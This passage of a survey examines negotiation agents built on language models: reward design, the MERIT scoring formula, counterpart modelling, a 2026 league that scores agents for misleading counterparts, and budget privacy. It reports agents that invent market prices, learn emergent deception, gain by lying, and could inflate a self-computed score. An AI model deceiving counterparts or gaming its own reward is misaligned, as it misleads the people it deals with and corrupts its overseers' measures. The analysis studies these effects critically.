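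*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a company could train on its own records. The method collects a batch of finished conversations and trains a model to predict the final reward from each reply. It then uses those predictions to improve the agent, which collects the next batch. The agents played some of the same games as SocialRL's, with each agent's own points as the reward, divided by 5 in Deal or No Deal and by 18 in CaSiNo. A discount for each turn favored quick agreements. A language model played the customers, but the training used only the records, and the reward could be calculated without the counterpart's values.

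In Deal or No Deal and Job Interview, these agents learned to reveal less about their own values, make more use of what the counterpart said, and concede on minor points to gain on major ones. Hua and colleagues describe similar changes in their agents. The two studies' scores are not comparable, but agents can evidently learn the same habits from rewards without a reference agreement.

Because it is so simple, the Fin AI reward can't distinguish a hard scenario from a badly played one. In the division game, 6 points would earn 0.6 against both A and B. GRPO compensates during training by comparing attempts at the same scenario, but anyone reading the scores afterwards lacks that comparison. It would be useful to compare the results with a reference agreement while keeping that agreement out of the reward.

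### What the counterpart receives

Neither reward gives the agent credit for the counterpart's gains. Hua and colleagues don't report what the counterparts received, but the price domains allow an estimate. The buyer's and seller's shares in a Marketplace deal add up to 1, so a buyer that averages 0.838 leaves sellers with at most 0.16 on average. In Calendar, the trained agent scheduled a meeting in 74 percent of cases, while a model trained only for Marketplace did so in 92 percent. Some of that difference comes from meetings that the other person wanted and didn't get. The Craigslist buyer also learned to support its offers with invented market prices.

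Tabacof and Joglekar measured the buyers' results. The table shows how training changed each side's average utility in the scenarios where both the trained and the untrained seller reached a deal.

| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Change in joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | standard | +0.025 | −0.013 | +0.011 |
| 4.5 billion | standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
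| 12 billion | standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 2.3 billion | triple | +0.034 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| 4.5 billion | triple | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion | triple | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | triple | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion | ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

The reward was the same in every row, but the buyers' losses ranged from nothing to the seller's entire gain. At the standard rate, the two larger sellers took about 90% of their gain from the buyer. At the triple rate, they gained about as much but the buyer lost only half that amount, so the other half of their gain came from better contracts. The seller that had overfitted to GPT buyers created no extra value.

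A selfish seller has a reason to look for better contracts, because giving up something it values little may get it something it values more. But it has no reason to prefer such trades to pushing harder on price. Between 75 and 81 percent of the larger sellers' gains came from terms like price, where the two sides want opposite things. These sellers also learned to propose terms in their first message. At the triple rate, the largest one did so in almost every negotiation, up from about a quarter. Its opening messages covered about 70 percent of the contract's terms on average, and would have given it 0.76 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged.

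The buyers had started from a strong position. On a scale from each side's worst contract to its best, the average contract with the untrained 31-billion-parameter seller was worth 0.54 to the seller and about 0.66 to the buyer. After training at the triple rate, it was worth 0.62 to each. Selfish training therefore produced an even split here, at least on this scale, but nothing in the reward would have kept the seller from going further against weaker buyers.

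*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, gives another example of a selfish reward that reduces waste. It compares two rewards for Deal or No Deal, both calculated from the agent's own points. The first is proportional to those points for any deal. The second also subtracts a penalty for deals below a quality threshold, so that walking away is better than accepting them. The penalty raised the agent's average share of its maximum from 0.55 to 0.70 and the rate of Pareto-optimal outcomes from 29 to 50 percent. It also lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 90 to 78 percent, and the counterpart gets nothing when a negotiation fails.

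## A buyer told to guess the seller's cost and score itself

The reward in Tabacof and Joglekar's study depends only on the seller's own preferences. By contrast, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) gives a buyer a scoring formula that contains the seller's cost and tells it to guess that cost. An earlier version, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), has the same formula under another name.

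Neither paper uses reinforcement learning. The 2025 paper calls the score a reward signal, but the score is text in the prompt and never changes the model. The buyer can use it to compare possible deals before writing its next message. The 2026 paper adds an imitation experiment. In Liu and colleagues' buyer training, the program had the seller's actual cost, so the surplus share it used as a reward was exact. Here the buyer calculates its own score during the negotiation from a guess at the seller's cost, so a wrong guess makes the score wrong.

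### The formula and the survey behind it

The score, called MERIT, is

1.0139 × CS + 0.8812 × NP + 1.1049 × AR

- CS, consumer surplus, is (budget − price)/(budget − cost), which is the buyer's surplus share.
- NP, negotiation power, is (asking price − price)/(asking price − cost). It measures how far the buyer moved the seller from its first price toward its cost.
- AR, acquisition ratio, measures how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted. It is always 1 when only one product is for sale.

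The maximum is 3, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

Oh and colleagues calculate AR by converting both items into lists of numbers with a text model and comparing the lists. By this measure, a budget smartphone is a closer substitute for a flagship phone (0.77) than a gaming smartphone is (0.74). The formula uses a proxy even for the buyer's own preferences, which the designers could have written down.

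The weights come from a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants compared 20 pairs of negotiations from the buyer's point of view. In ten pairs, both buyers got the product they wanted, and in the other ten, they bought different products. Oh and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted which negotiation participants preferred, then scaled them to sum to 3. The 2026 paper reports 180 participants, 20 for each of nine products. The 2025 paper mentions only 20 but gives identical weights.

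The formula predicted people's choices with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of this advantage was guaranteed, because profit doesn't account for which product the buyer got. The survey also kept only people who gave the expected answer in at least seven of the ten same-product pairs. If the expected answer was the cheaper deal, this filter removed people who cared about something other than price.

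The survey provides little support for including the seller's hidden cost in the formula. The sample questionnaire lists asking prices but no costs, so participants apparently didn't know what share of the range a buyer had captured. When two buyers purchase the same camera, the one who pays less scores higher on both CS and NP, whatever the seller's cost.

### A higher guess gives a higher score

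In the paper's example, the buyer has a budget of $500, the seller asks for $550, and the buyer considers a deal at $450. At one point the buyer guesses that the seller's cost is $400, which gives a CS of 50/100, or 0.50, and an NP of 100/150, or 0.67. In another thought it guesses $350, and the values fall to 0.33 and 0.50. The same $450 deal gets these scores at various guesses:

| Guessed cost | CS | NP | Total score |
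|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.71 |
| $350 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| $400 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| $440 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 2.75 |
| $450 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The camera's true cost in the simulator is $400, so the evaluator scores the deal at 2.20 whatever cost the buyer guesses. But the buyer can raise the score it gives itself without getting a lower price, and that score is highest when it assumes the seller makes no profit.

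The prompt tells the buyer to maximize its reward by estimating the cost "as low as realistically possible", but a low estimate reduces the reward for any given price. The instruction makes more sense as bargaining advice, because a low guess makes the current offer look poor and gives the buyer a reason to keep bargaining. After guessing $350, the buyer in the example planned to make the seller think it might walk away.

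In another negotiation, the buyer first guessed that the seller's cost was $300, which it called "probably a bit low", and raised the guess to $350 after the seller came down by only $50. This inference is reasonable but informal, unlike the statistical estimates that other agents make from offers. For a camera deal at $450, the revision alone would raise the buyer's score from 1.71 to 1.88.

The guess also affects how much risk the buyer should take. Any single-product deal earns 1.10 from the AR term, so the camera buyer scores about 1.40 even if it spends its whole budget. Suppose the seller offers $500 and the buyer could insist on $450, at the risk of losing the deal. If the buyer believes the cost is $400, insisting raises its expected score only if it works more than 64 percent of the time. With a guess of $350, the threshold is 70 percent, because each dollar saved adds less to the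 score relative to the fixed value of a deal. A lower guess therefore gives the buyer less reason to take the risk, though it may also make the buyer more confident that the seller will give in.

The buyer can't learn to inflate its score because the score never updates the model. Using the self-computed score as a training reward would let the buyer earn 3 for every single-product deal by guessing that the cost equals the price. Using the true cost would prevent this, but then only a simulator could calculate the reward.

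### Graded by the formula it was given

Oh and colleagues compared three kinds of buyer: one that reasons before each message but has no formula, one that follows Xia and colleagues' script of steadily rising offers, and one that has the formula in its prompt. Five older GPT and Gemini models bought from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and six mostly newer models bought from DeepSeek-V3.2. In some markets the buyer could choose among four products. The table shows average MERIT scores, calculated with the true costs.

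| Seller | Products | Reasoning only | Scripted offers | Formula in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | one | 1.160 | 1.060 | 1.576 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | four | 1.360 | 1.414 | 1.576 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | one | 1.582 | 0.997 | 1.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | four | 1.541 | 1.114 | 1.789 |

The buyer with the formula had an advantage because it knew how the evaluator would grade it. The score also gives a lot of credit for reaching any deal. The scripted buyers closed 36 percent of single-product negotiations with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 97 percent for buyers with the formula. But dividing the average scores by the deal rates gives about 2.75 per completed deal for the scripted buyers and 1.81 for the buyers with the formula.

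Oh and colleagues therefore also report the buyer's profit, counting a failed negotiation as zero. These are their single-product results for three of the buyers:

| Buyer | Method | MERIT score | Deals | Profit per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning only | 1.849 | 99.6% | $22.5 |
| | Scripted offers | 1.423 | 50.4% | $25.1 |
| | Formula in prompt | 2.027 | 99.1% | $30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reasoning only | 1.675 | 100% | $14.4 |
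| | Scripted offers | 0.333 | 12.2% | $6.3 |
| | Formula in prompt | 1.874 | 99.8% | $24.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning only | 1.457 | 99.8% | $6.1 |
| | Scripted offers | 1.856 | 67.1% | $40.6 |
| | Formula in prompt | 1.778 | 99.8% | $19.6 |

The formula prompt also earned more profit than reasoning alone, so its gain is not an artifact of the metric. The comparison with the script is less clear. With Sonnet 4.5, the script earned twice as much as the formula prompt but scored only 4 percent higher. With GPT-5.1, it earned slightly more than reasoning alone but scored far lower. The published average prices don't resolve the comparison, because the script's completed deals were for cheaper products. For its GPT-5.1 deals, adding the average price to the profit per deal gives an average budget of about $235, compared with $301 across all nine products.

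The improvement may have come from thinking about the seller rather than from the formula. Oh and colleagues also tried a prompt without a score, which asks the buyer to state the seller's likely minimum price, judge how flexible the seller is, and consider how the seller will react to the next offer. In single-product negotiations, this prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 1.120 to 1.636, compared with 1.606 with the formula. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 1.708 to 1.832, compared with 1.760 with the formula. Results with four products were similar. However, the formula may have influenced this prompt, because Gemini wrote it after seeing negotiations by buyers that had used the formula.

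The imitation experiment also removes the guess. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter open model on negotiations that people had preferred, without the seller's private thoughts. With four products, the model's score rose from 0.986 to 1.459, higher than the 1.410 it reached with the formula prompt. With one product, it barely improved, from 1.325 to 1.332.

### Language models as judges

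Oh and colleagues also had a language model, Gemma 3, read pairs of negotiations and pick the one more favorable to the buyer. It picked the formula prompt over the script about 85 percent of the time, and over reasoning alone roughly 70 to 83 percent of the time. This check is not independent, because the judge answered a question taken from the survey that produced the weights. The judge's sample prompt also includes the seller's private thoughts, such as a plan to sell for more than $400, so the judge could see what the buyer had to guess. And since scripted buyers often failed to reach a deal, many of the comparisons with the script were probably between a purchase and no purchase.

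How closely such judges agree with people depends on the question. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had legal experts rate 50 simulated mediations on each of three measures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.344 on the parties' satisfaction, 0.529 on whether the parties had reached consensus, and 0.613 on the risk of a lawsuit. On satisfaction, three language models' agreement with the experts ranged from 0.229 to 0.358. Satisfaction is the measure closest to a party's hidden utility, and the experts agreed on it least, even though they read the full record.

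*Everyone is unique* (2026), a study of debt collection, reports better results for a model that scored how pleasant a conversation was. Five people rated 200 dialogues with an agreement of 0.566, and nearly 73 percent of the model's scores were within one standard deviation of theirs.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to rate bargaining agents' honesty from 0 to 4. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments almost identically, with a correlation of 0.979, but the two models differed on which statements were misleading and which were outright lies. Such scores are more reliable for comparing agents than for measuring how honest any one of them is. The human check covered only 20 negotiations, all rated by one person, who was an author of the paper.

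### Accurate beliefs, ordinary trades

The MERIT prompt is based on the assumption that a buyer will bargain better if it thinks about the seller's hidden cost. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested a related assumption by telling agents what the counterpart wanted. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, model, color and warranty. Neither side, one side or both received the counterpart's preferences, with 100 negotiations in each condition. An informed agent saw which terms were critical, important or flexible for the counterpart, but not the exact weights. Its prompt also advised it to use the counterpart's critical terms as leverage and to offer just enough to get a deal.

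A language model measured the agents' beliefs by reading their reasoning and noting what they thought the counterpart wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed agents exceeded about 70 percent accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. Their prompts listed the answers, so this shows that they used the list in their reasoning but doesn't show whether they could have inferred the preferences without it. Uninformed agents also did better than chance.

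The outcomes changed much less. Utility runs from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best.

| Who was informed | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two and could be due to chance. More negotiations also failed. If the averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment, counting failures as zero would cancel the buyer's gain and leave the seller clearly worse off.

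Sellers tended to move their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got an average price within $1,000 of what other sellers got. The final price had little to do with how much either side cared about price, but it followed the first price proposed.

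Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down a trade before each offer, naming something to concede and something to demand. This did not bring deals measurably closer to Pareto-optimal, and among informed agents it raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 percent. Information did reduce waste, cutting the average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract from 0.084 to 0.053, but the informed side did not reliably get more.

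The instructions may explain some of this generosity. They told every agent that making a deal was important and that any deal above its minimum was better than none. The minimum was the worst possible contract. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller still raised the buyer's utility, by 0.070, while the seller's fell by only 0.016.

### When knowing less gets a better price

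Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in bargaining over price alone. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with the same model on both sides. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer captured 58 to 70 percent of the bargaining range. When only the buyer knew both, the seller captured 62 to 68 percent.

The uninformed agents knew only the range of possible limits for the counterpart, and they opened near the end that favored them. In about two thirds of negotiations, their first offer was beyond what the counterpart could accept. Informed agents rarely did this. They made more moderate first offers and conceded more. An optimistic wrong guess about the counterpart's limit can therefore be more useful than knowing the limit, which may be why it helps to tell a MERIT buyer to guess low. In this experiment the two limits always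 left room for a deal, so a bold opening was less risky than it would be in a real market.

Training can teach an agent to use knowledge of the seller's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer in negotiations where it knew that limit, rewarding it for its own share of the surplus. The average price fell by about 45 percent of the bargaining range. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained buyer lowered the price by only 12 to 21 percent. The judge's honesty rating for the buyer also fell, by 0.35 points.

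Zhang and colleagues measure how accurate a model's beliefs are separately from how well it uses them. In TERMS-Bench, each model reports what it believes about the counterpart's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but came ninth in surplus captured. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for these hidden traits closed only 1 percent of the gap between its results and near-optimal play. Revealing the actual traits closed the rest. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either kind of information. A buyer guessing a seller's cost has only a range of possibilities to act on. Evidently, a strong model has trouble doing that, though it can exploit a known limit, at least against a program that follows fixed rules.

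The newest models respond more strongly to exact information, but it sometimes worsens their results. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents traded two resources. Each agent knew either how the counterpart ranked the resources or exactly how much the counterpart valued each one. Knowing exact values rather than rankings raised joint gains from 72 to 86 percent of the maximum for Claude Sonnet 5 pairs, but lowered them from 98 to 91 percent for GPT-6 Sol pairs. GPT-6 Sol agents also made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total.

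Even Claude Sonnet 5, which did better on average, sometimes lost value this way. In one market, two of its agents who knew only the rankings swapped two units for two and got the highest possible joint gain. With exact values, one of them got two units for one. That agent gained more from the trade, but the pair's joint gain was only 75 percent of the maximum.

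## A 2026 competition that pays agents to mislead their counterpart

An agent trying to work out its counterpart's preferences often faces a counterpart doing the same. In the 2026 Automated Negotiation League, agents earn points for a good deal and for misleading the counterpart about what they want, according to ANAC's call for participation, *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026). ANAC runs this league alongside the Human-Agent league, but only programs compete and no humans rate them.

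### The rules and the score

Two agents try to agree on a single deal that covers several issues. They take turns, and each can accept the latest offer, make a counteroffer or walk away. Both know how many rounds they have. Each knows its own utility function and its reservation value, the utility it gets without a deal, but not the counterpart's. Agents meet the same counterpart more than once but are not allowed to store anything between negotiations. They can exchange only offers and replies to them, so an agent has to mislead through what it proposes.

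Each agent also has to estimate the counterpart's utility function. The organizers compare this estimate with the real function using Kendall's tau-b, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. For every pair of possible deals, it checks whether both functions prefer the same one, with a correction for ties. The result, d, is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. ANAC converts it to an accuracy between 0 and 1:

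τ = (1 + d)/2

For a deal o, agent A's score is

(u(o) − r)/(max u − r) + τ(A)/(τ(A) + τ(B))

where u is A's utility function, r is its reservation value, τ(A) is the accuracy of A's estimate of B, and τ(B) is the accuracy of B's estimate of A. The first term, called the advantage, is 0 for no deal and 1 for A's best possible deal. The second is A's share of one extra point, and B gets the rest.

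Suppose agents A and B each have a reservation value of 0.2 and a best deal worth 1. They sign a deal worth 0.7 to A and 0.6 to B. A's estimate of B's preferences has a correlation of 0.6 with B's real preferences, while B's estimate of A's preferences has a correlation of −0.2 with A's real ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 |
| Accuracy of estimate | 0.8 | 0.4 |
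| Share of the extra point | 0.8/1.2 = 0.667 | 0.4/1.2 = 0.333 |
| Score | 1.29 | 0.83 |

A can increase its share of the extra point by estimating B's preferences more accurately or by misleading B about its own. An agent that provides no estimate gets an accuracy of 0 and none of the extra point. The scoring also gives agents a reason to report their best guess, since a less accurate one would lower their score.

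Two agents with usable estimates always divide exactly one point, so misleading the counterpart can only move points from one agent to the other. As the formula is written, they divide the point even if they reach no deal. If A and B had reached no deal but kept their estimates unchanged, A would still have scored 0.67, slightly more than its advantage from the deal.

### Training on a counterpart's belief

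Part of this score depends on B's real preferences and B's estimate of A's preferences, neither of which A can see. In the official tournament, only the organizers have both. But entrants can run tournaments on their own computers, where the software reports the agent's advantage, deception and total score, according to ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial*. An entrant could therefore use the software as a simulator and train an agent on the full score. A company bargaining with another company's agent could not do this, because it would have no access to that agent's estimate.

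What an agent learns from this reward depends on how its training counterparts estimate its preferences. Two of ANAC's three sample agents base their estimates on how often the counterpart asks for each term. An agent trained against them would have an incentive to ask repeatedly for terms that have no value to it. The third sample agent assumes that its counterpart's preferences are the opposite of its own. No sequence of offers can change that estimate, so an agent trained against it would learn nothing about misleading a counterpart.

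Agents trained to mislead could also cause harm outside the competition. A counterpart's preferences can be estimated from its offers only if the two have a stable connection. Agents trained to break that connection make the estimates less accurate for everyone who negotiates with them. A designer could build an estimator that gives offers less weight, but it would then get less information from honest offers too. ANAC plans to include the entrants' source code in its software package, so future entrants will at least be able to test their estimators against agents built to mislead.

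Agents can also learn to mislead without a reward for it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the fall in their trained buyer's honesty as emergent deception because they rewarded the buyer only for its share of the surplus. In *PieArena* (2026), a comparison of language models in realistic negotiations, models that lied more than their counterparts tended to capture more of the joint gain. Their share was on average 3.2 percentage points higher for each one-unit increase in the difference between the two lie rates. This is a correlation, and stronger models may both lie more and bargain better for other reasons. Offers in the league also carry the risk that the counterpart will accept them, which a lie in a message does not.

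### A misleading offer that costs both sides

ANAC motivates the challenge with an example of two people dividing a fruit basket. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas. Bart's order is the reverse. In an honest negotiation, Anna takes the cherries, Bart takes the bananas, and they split the apples. But if Anna knows what Bart likes and pretends to like bananas best too, she can offer him the bananas as if it were a concession and keep both the cherries and the apples.

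Suppose each person's favorite fruit is worth 6 points to them, the apples 3 and the remaining fruit 1. Honest bargaining gives each of them 7.5 points, while Anna's trick gives her 9 and Bart 6. The total is 15 either way, so the trick only moves points from Bart to Anna.

Misleading offers can also make both sides worse off, especially if the counterpart is trying to maximize joint utility. In the earlier two-issue example, the supplier values early payment at 0.7 and slow delivery at 0.3. If the company values fast delivery at 0.6 and late payment at 0.4, the deal with the highest joint utility is early payment with fast delivery.

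The supplier wants to hide that payment matters most to it. It first asks for early payment and slow delivery, which would be ideal for it whichever issue it cared about more. It then offers late payment with slow delivery, as if it could give way on payment but not on delivery. The company uses the Bayesian method from the earlier example, with the same two candidates and an assumed target of 0.8. The second offer is worth 0.7 to a delivery-first supplier but 0.3 to a payment-first one, so the company becomes 95 percent sure that the supplier cares more about delivery. Averaging over the two candidates, it estimates that slow delivery is worth 0.68 to the supplier and early payment 0.32.

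| Deal | Company's utility | Supplier's utility, estimated | Supplier's utility, real | Joint utility, estimated | Joint utility, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early payment, slow delivery | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Early payment, fast delivery | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| Late payment, slow delivery | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.7 |
| Late payment, fast delivery | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

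The company accepts the supplier's second offer because it has the highest estimated joint utility, but its true joint utility is the lowest of the four. The company gets 0.4 and the supplier gets 0.3, while the best joint deal would have given them 0.6 and 0.7. The false estimate hurts this company because its goal includes the supplier's utility. A selfish company would have preferred early payment with fast delivery to this deal, whatever it believed about the supplier.

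The trick also fails by the league's own score. The company still has five of the six pairs of deals in the right order, so its accuracy is 0.83. If the supplier's own estimate is perfect and both reservation values are 0, the supplier's share of the extra point rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but its total score falls from 1.20 to 0.85. The supplier would have scored 1.25 if the company had refused the misleading offer and later settled on early payment with fast delivery, so the supplier is gambling that the company will refuse.

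Agents have more room to mislead when there are more possible deals. If an agent has a perfect estimate and lowers its counterpart's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.5, its share of the extra point rises from 0.53 to 0.67. The agent gains overall as long as the tactic lowers its own advantage by less than 0.14, even if the deal is worse for both sides.

### Hiding a budget

Agents also have legitimate reasons to hide information. An insurer that knows a customer would pay $3,000 can charge $3,000. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of Alice, whose agent has a $3,000 budget and offers $2,600, $2,850 and $2,950. The agent never states the budget, but its increases shrink from $250 to $100. If each later increase were also 40 percent of the one before, the offers would level off at about $3,017, close to the budget.

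Rani tested how well a program can make such inferences, using 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. The agent raised its offers according to a fixed formula that reached the full budget in the last round. Three prediction models, each trained on 2,000 negotiations, estimated the budget from the offers, their timing, the number of rounds and the final price. An estimate counted as correct if it was within about $300 of the true budget, or 5 percent of the range. Always choosing the middle of the range would be correct about 10 percent of the time.

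The defense adds random noise to each offer. The noise is largest in the early rounds and shrinks toward the end. The program caps each noisy offer at the budget.

| | Fixed policy | Randomized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Correct guesses, random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Correct guesses, neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
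| Convergence time (relative) | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| Agreed price divided by budget | 0.890 | 0.908 |

The noise cut the number of correct guesses by more than half, but it also reduced the number of deals by about 7 percent and made negotiations take 43 percent longer.

The increase in the last row's ratio also means a higher price for the buyer, though Rani calls the ratio "Nash surplus" and treats the increase as a small improvement. With a budget of $3,000, the average price would rise from $2,670 to $2,724. If the ratio covers only completed deals and a failed negotiation saves nothing, the buyer's average saving falls from 10.7 to 8.3 percent of the budget, a drop of more than a fifth.

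The benefit is probably smaller against a determined attacker. The three models had trained only on the fixed policy, so they had never seen noisy offers. Rani also tried a neural network that adapted to the noise, but it was right only 34.1 percent of the time, less often than the random forest that had not adapted, so it was not a strong test. All of the attackers only watched, whereas a real counterpart can make offers designed to reveal the budget.

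The method also has a formal guarantee called differential privacy. It limits how much more likely any set of offers can be under one budget than under a nearby one, to a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance. The proof requires the program to cap offers at a public ceiling, but the experiments capped them at the private budget, so the guarantee does not apply to the version Rani tested. Even if it did apply, it would be weak, because with the experiment's settings the paper's formula gives ε = 20 for the last round alone, which allows a factor of almost 500 million. Rani acknowledges that the total can be large and relies on the inference tests as the practical evidence.

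### Secrecy about limits and about priorities

A buyer who hides its exact limit mostly protects its share of the gain, but this can also make deals fail, which hurts both sides, as in Rani's simulation. Hiding which issues matter most can prevent trades that would benefit both sides, as it did with the supplier and the company.

The league's score rewards agents for hiding their priorities. Kendall's tau-b compares rankings of deals, so the estimate has to capture the counterpart's priorities but not its reservation value, the lowest utility it would accept. An agent could therefore reveal its reservation value without losing any of the extra point, although it might get a worse deal. An agent that stated its priorities but kept its reservation value secret would lose much of the extra point, even though this combination can make better deals possible.

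An agent also has some reason to keep its priorities private, particularly with a selfish counterpart. A company that knows how badly its supplier wants early payment, for example, can demand more in return for it.

But the score rewards an agent more for misleading its counterpart than for keeping its preferences private. Suppose A's estimate of B is perfect. If B learns nothing and its ranking of deals is unrelated to A's, B's accuracy is 0.5 and A gets two thirds of the extra point. If A misleads B into believing the exact reverse of the truth, B's accuracy is 0 and A gets the whole point. A designer who wanted to reward only privacy could count any accuracy below 0.5 as 0.5 when calculating the other agent's share, so that an agent would gain nothing by making its counterpart's beliefs worse than a random guess.

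### Why one ranking is not enough

ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on August 20, 2026, according to the league's website, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). ChangAgent led the closing leaderboard of the season's regular tournaments with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. A default agent had 1,245. This leaderboard was not the official result, and Snake was not among the 32 agents ANAC admitted to the official competition.

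The leaderboard lists only names and totals, so it doesn't show how many points came from deals and how many from misleading, or whether any of the leaders had learned their strategies. A learned agent shared first place in the main league a year earlier, when an agent had to make a series of related deals with different counterparts. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes this agent, SAC Agent, which used a reinforcement learning algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic to decide how quickly to concede. Its final score of 0.399 was the average of 0.733 in the central role, negotiating with several agents in turn, and 0.064 in the role of one of those agents.

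A change in the list of entrants can also change who wins. Renting studied how to evaluate negotiation agents and found that their results can be non-transitive: A does better than B, and B does better than C, but C does better than A. Suppose three agents earn these utilities against each other:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.7 | 0.6 |
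| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.6 |

Agents A, B and C are tied. If someone enters a second copy of B, and the two copies earn 0.6 against each other, A's average rises to 0.63 and C's falls to 0.57, so A wins. A second copy of C would have made B the winner, though the original agents are the same in both cases.

Large tournaments can make this worse. Twenty agents and ten scenarios require 1,900 negotiations even without repeats, so organizers often begin with a group stage. Renting points out that how they group the agents can then affect the final ranking. Research has the same problem, because a new agent that beats a standard set of earlier ones may only have specialized in that set. The league's extra point probably adds to the problem, since a tactic that fools one kind of estimator may fail against another.

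Rankings also depend on the metric. Renting found that the order of the agents often changed with the criterion, for example from individual to joint utility, and concluded that a single best metric is "improbable". One top-performing agent failed to reach a deal in about 11 percent of its negotiations. That may be a good strategy for the agent, but the group loses possible gains.

Renting proposes studying specific applications, such as scheduling meetings, where the task itself helps determine what counts as success. In some of these applications, there may be little reason to pick a winner.
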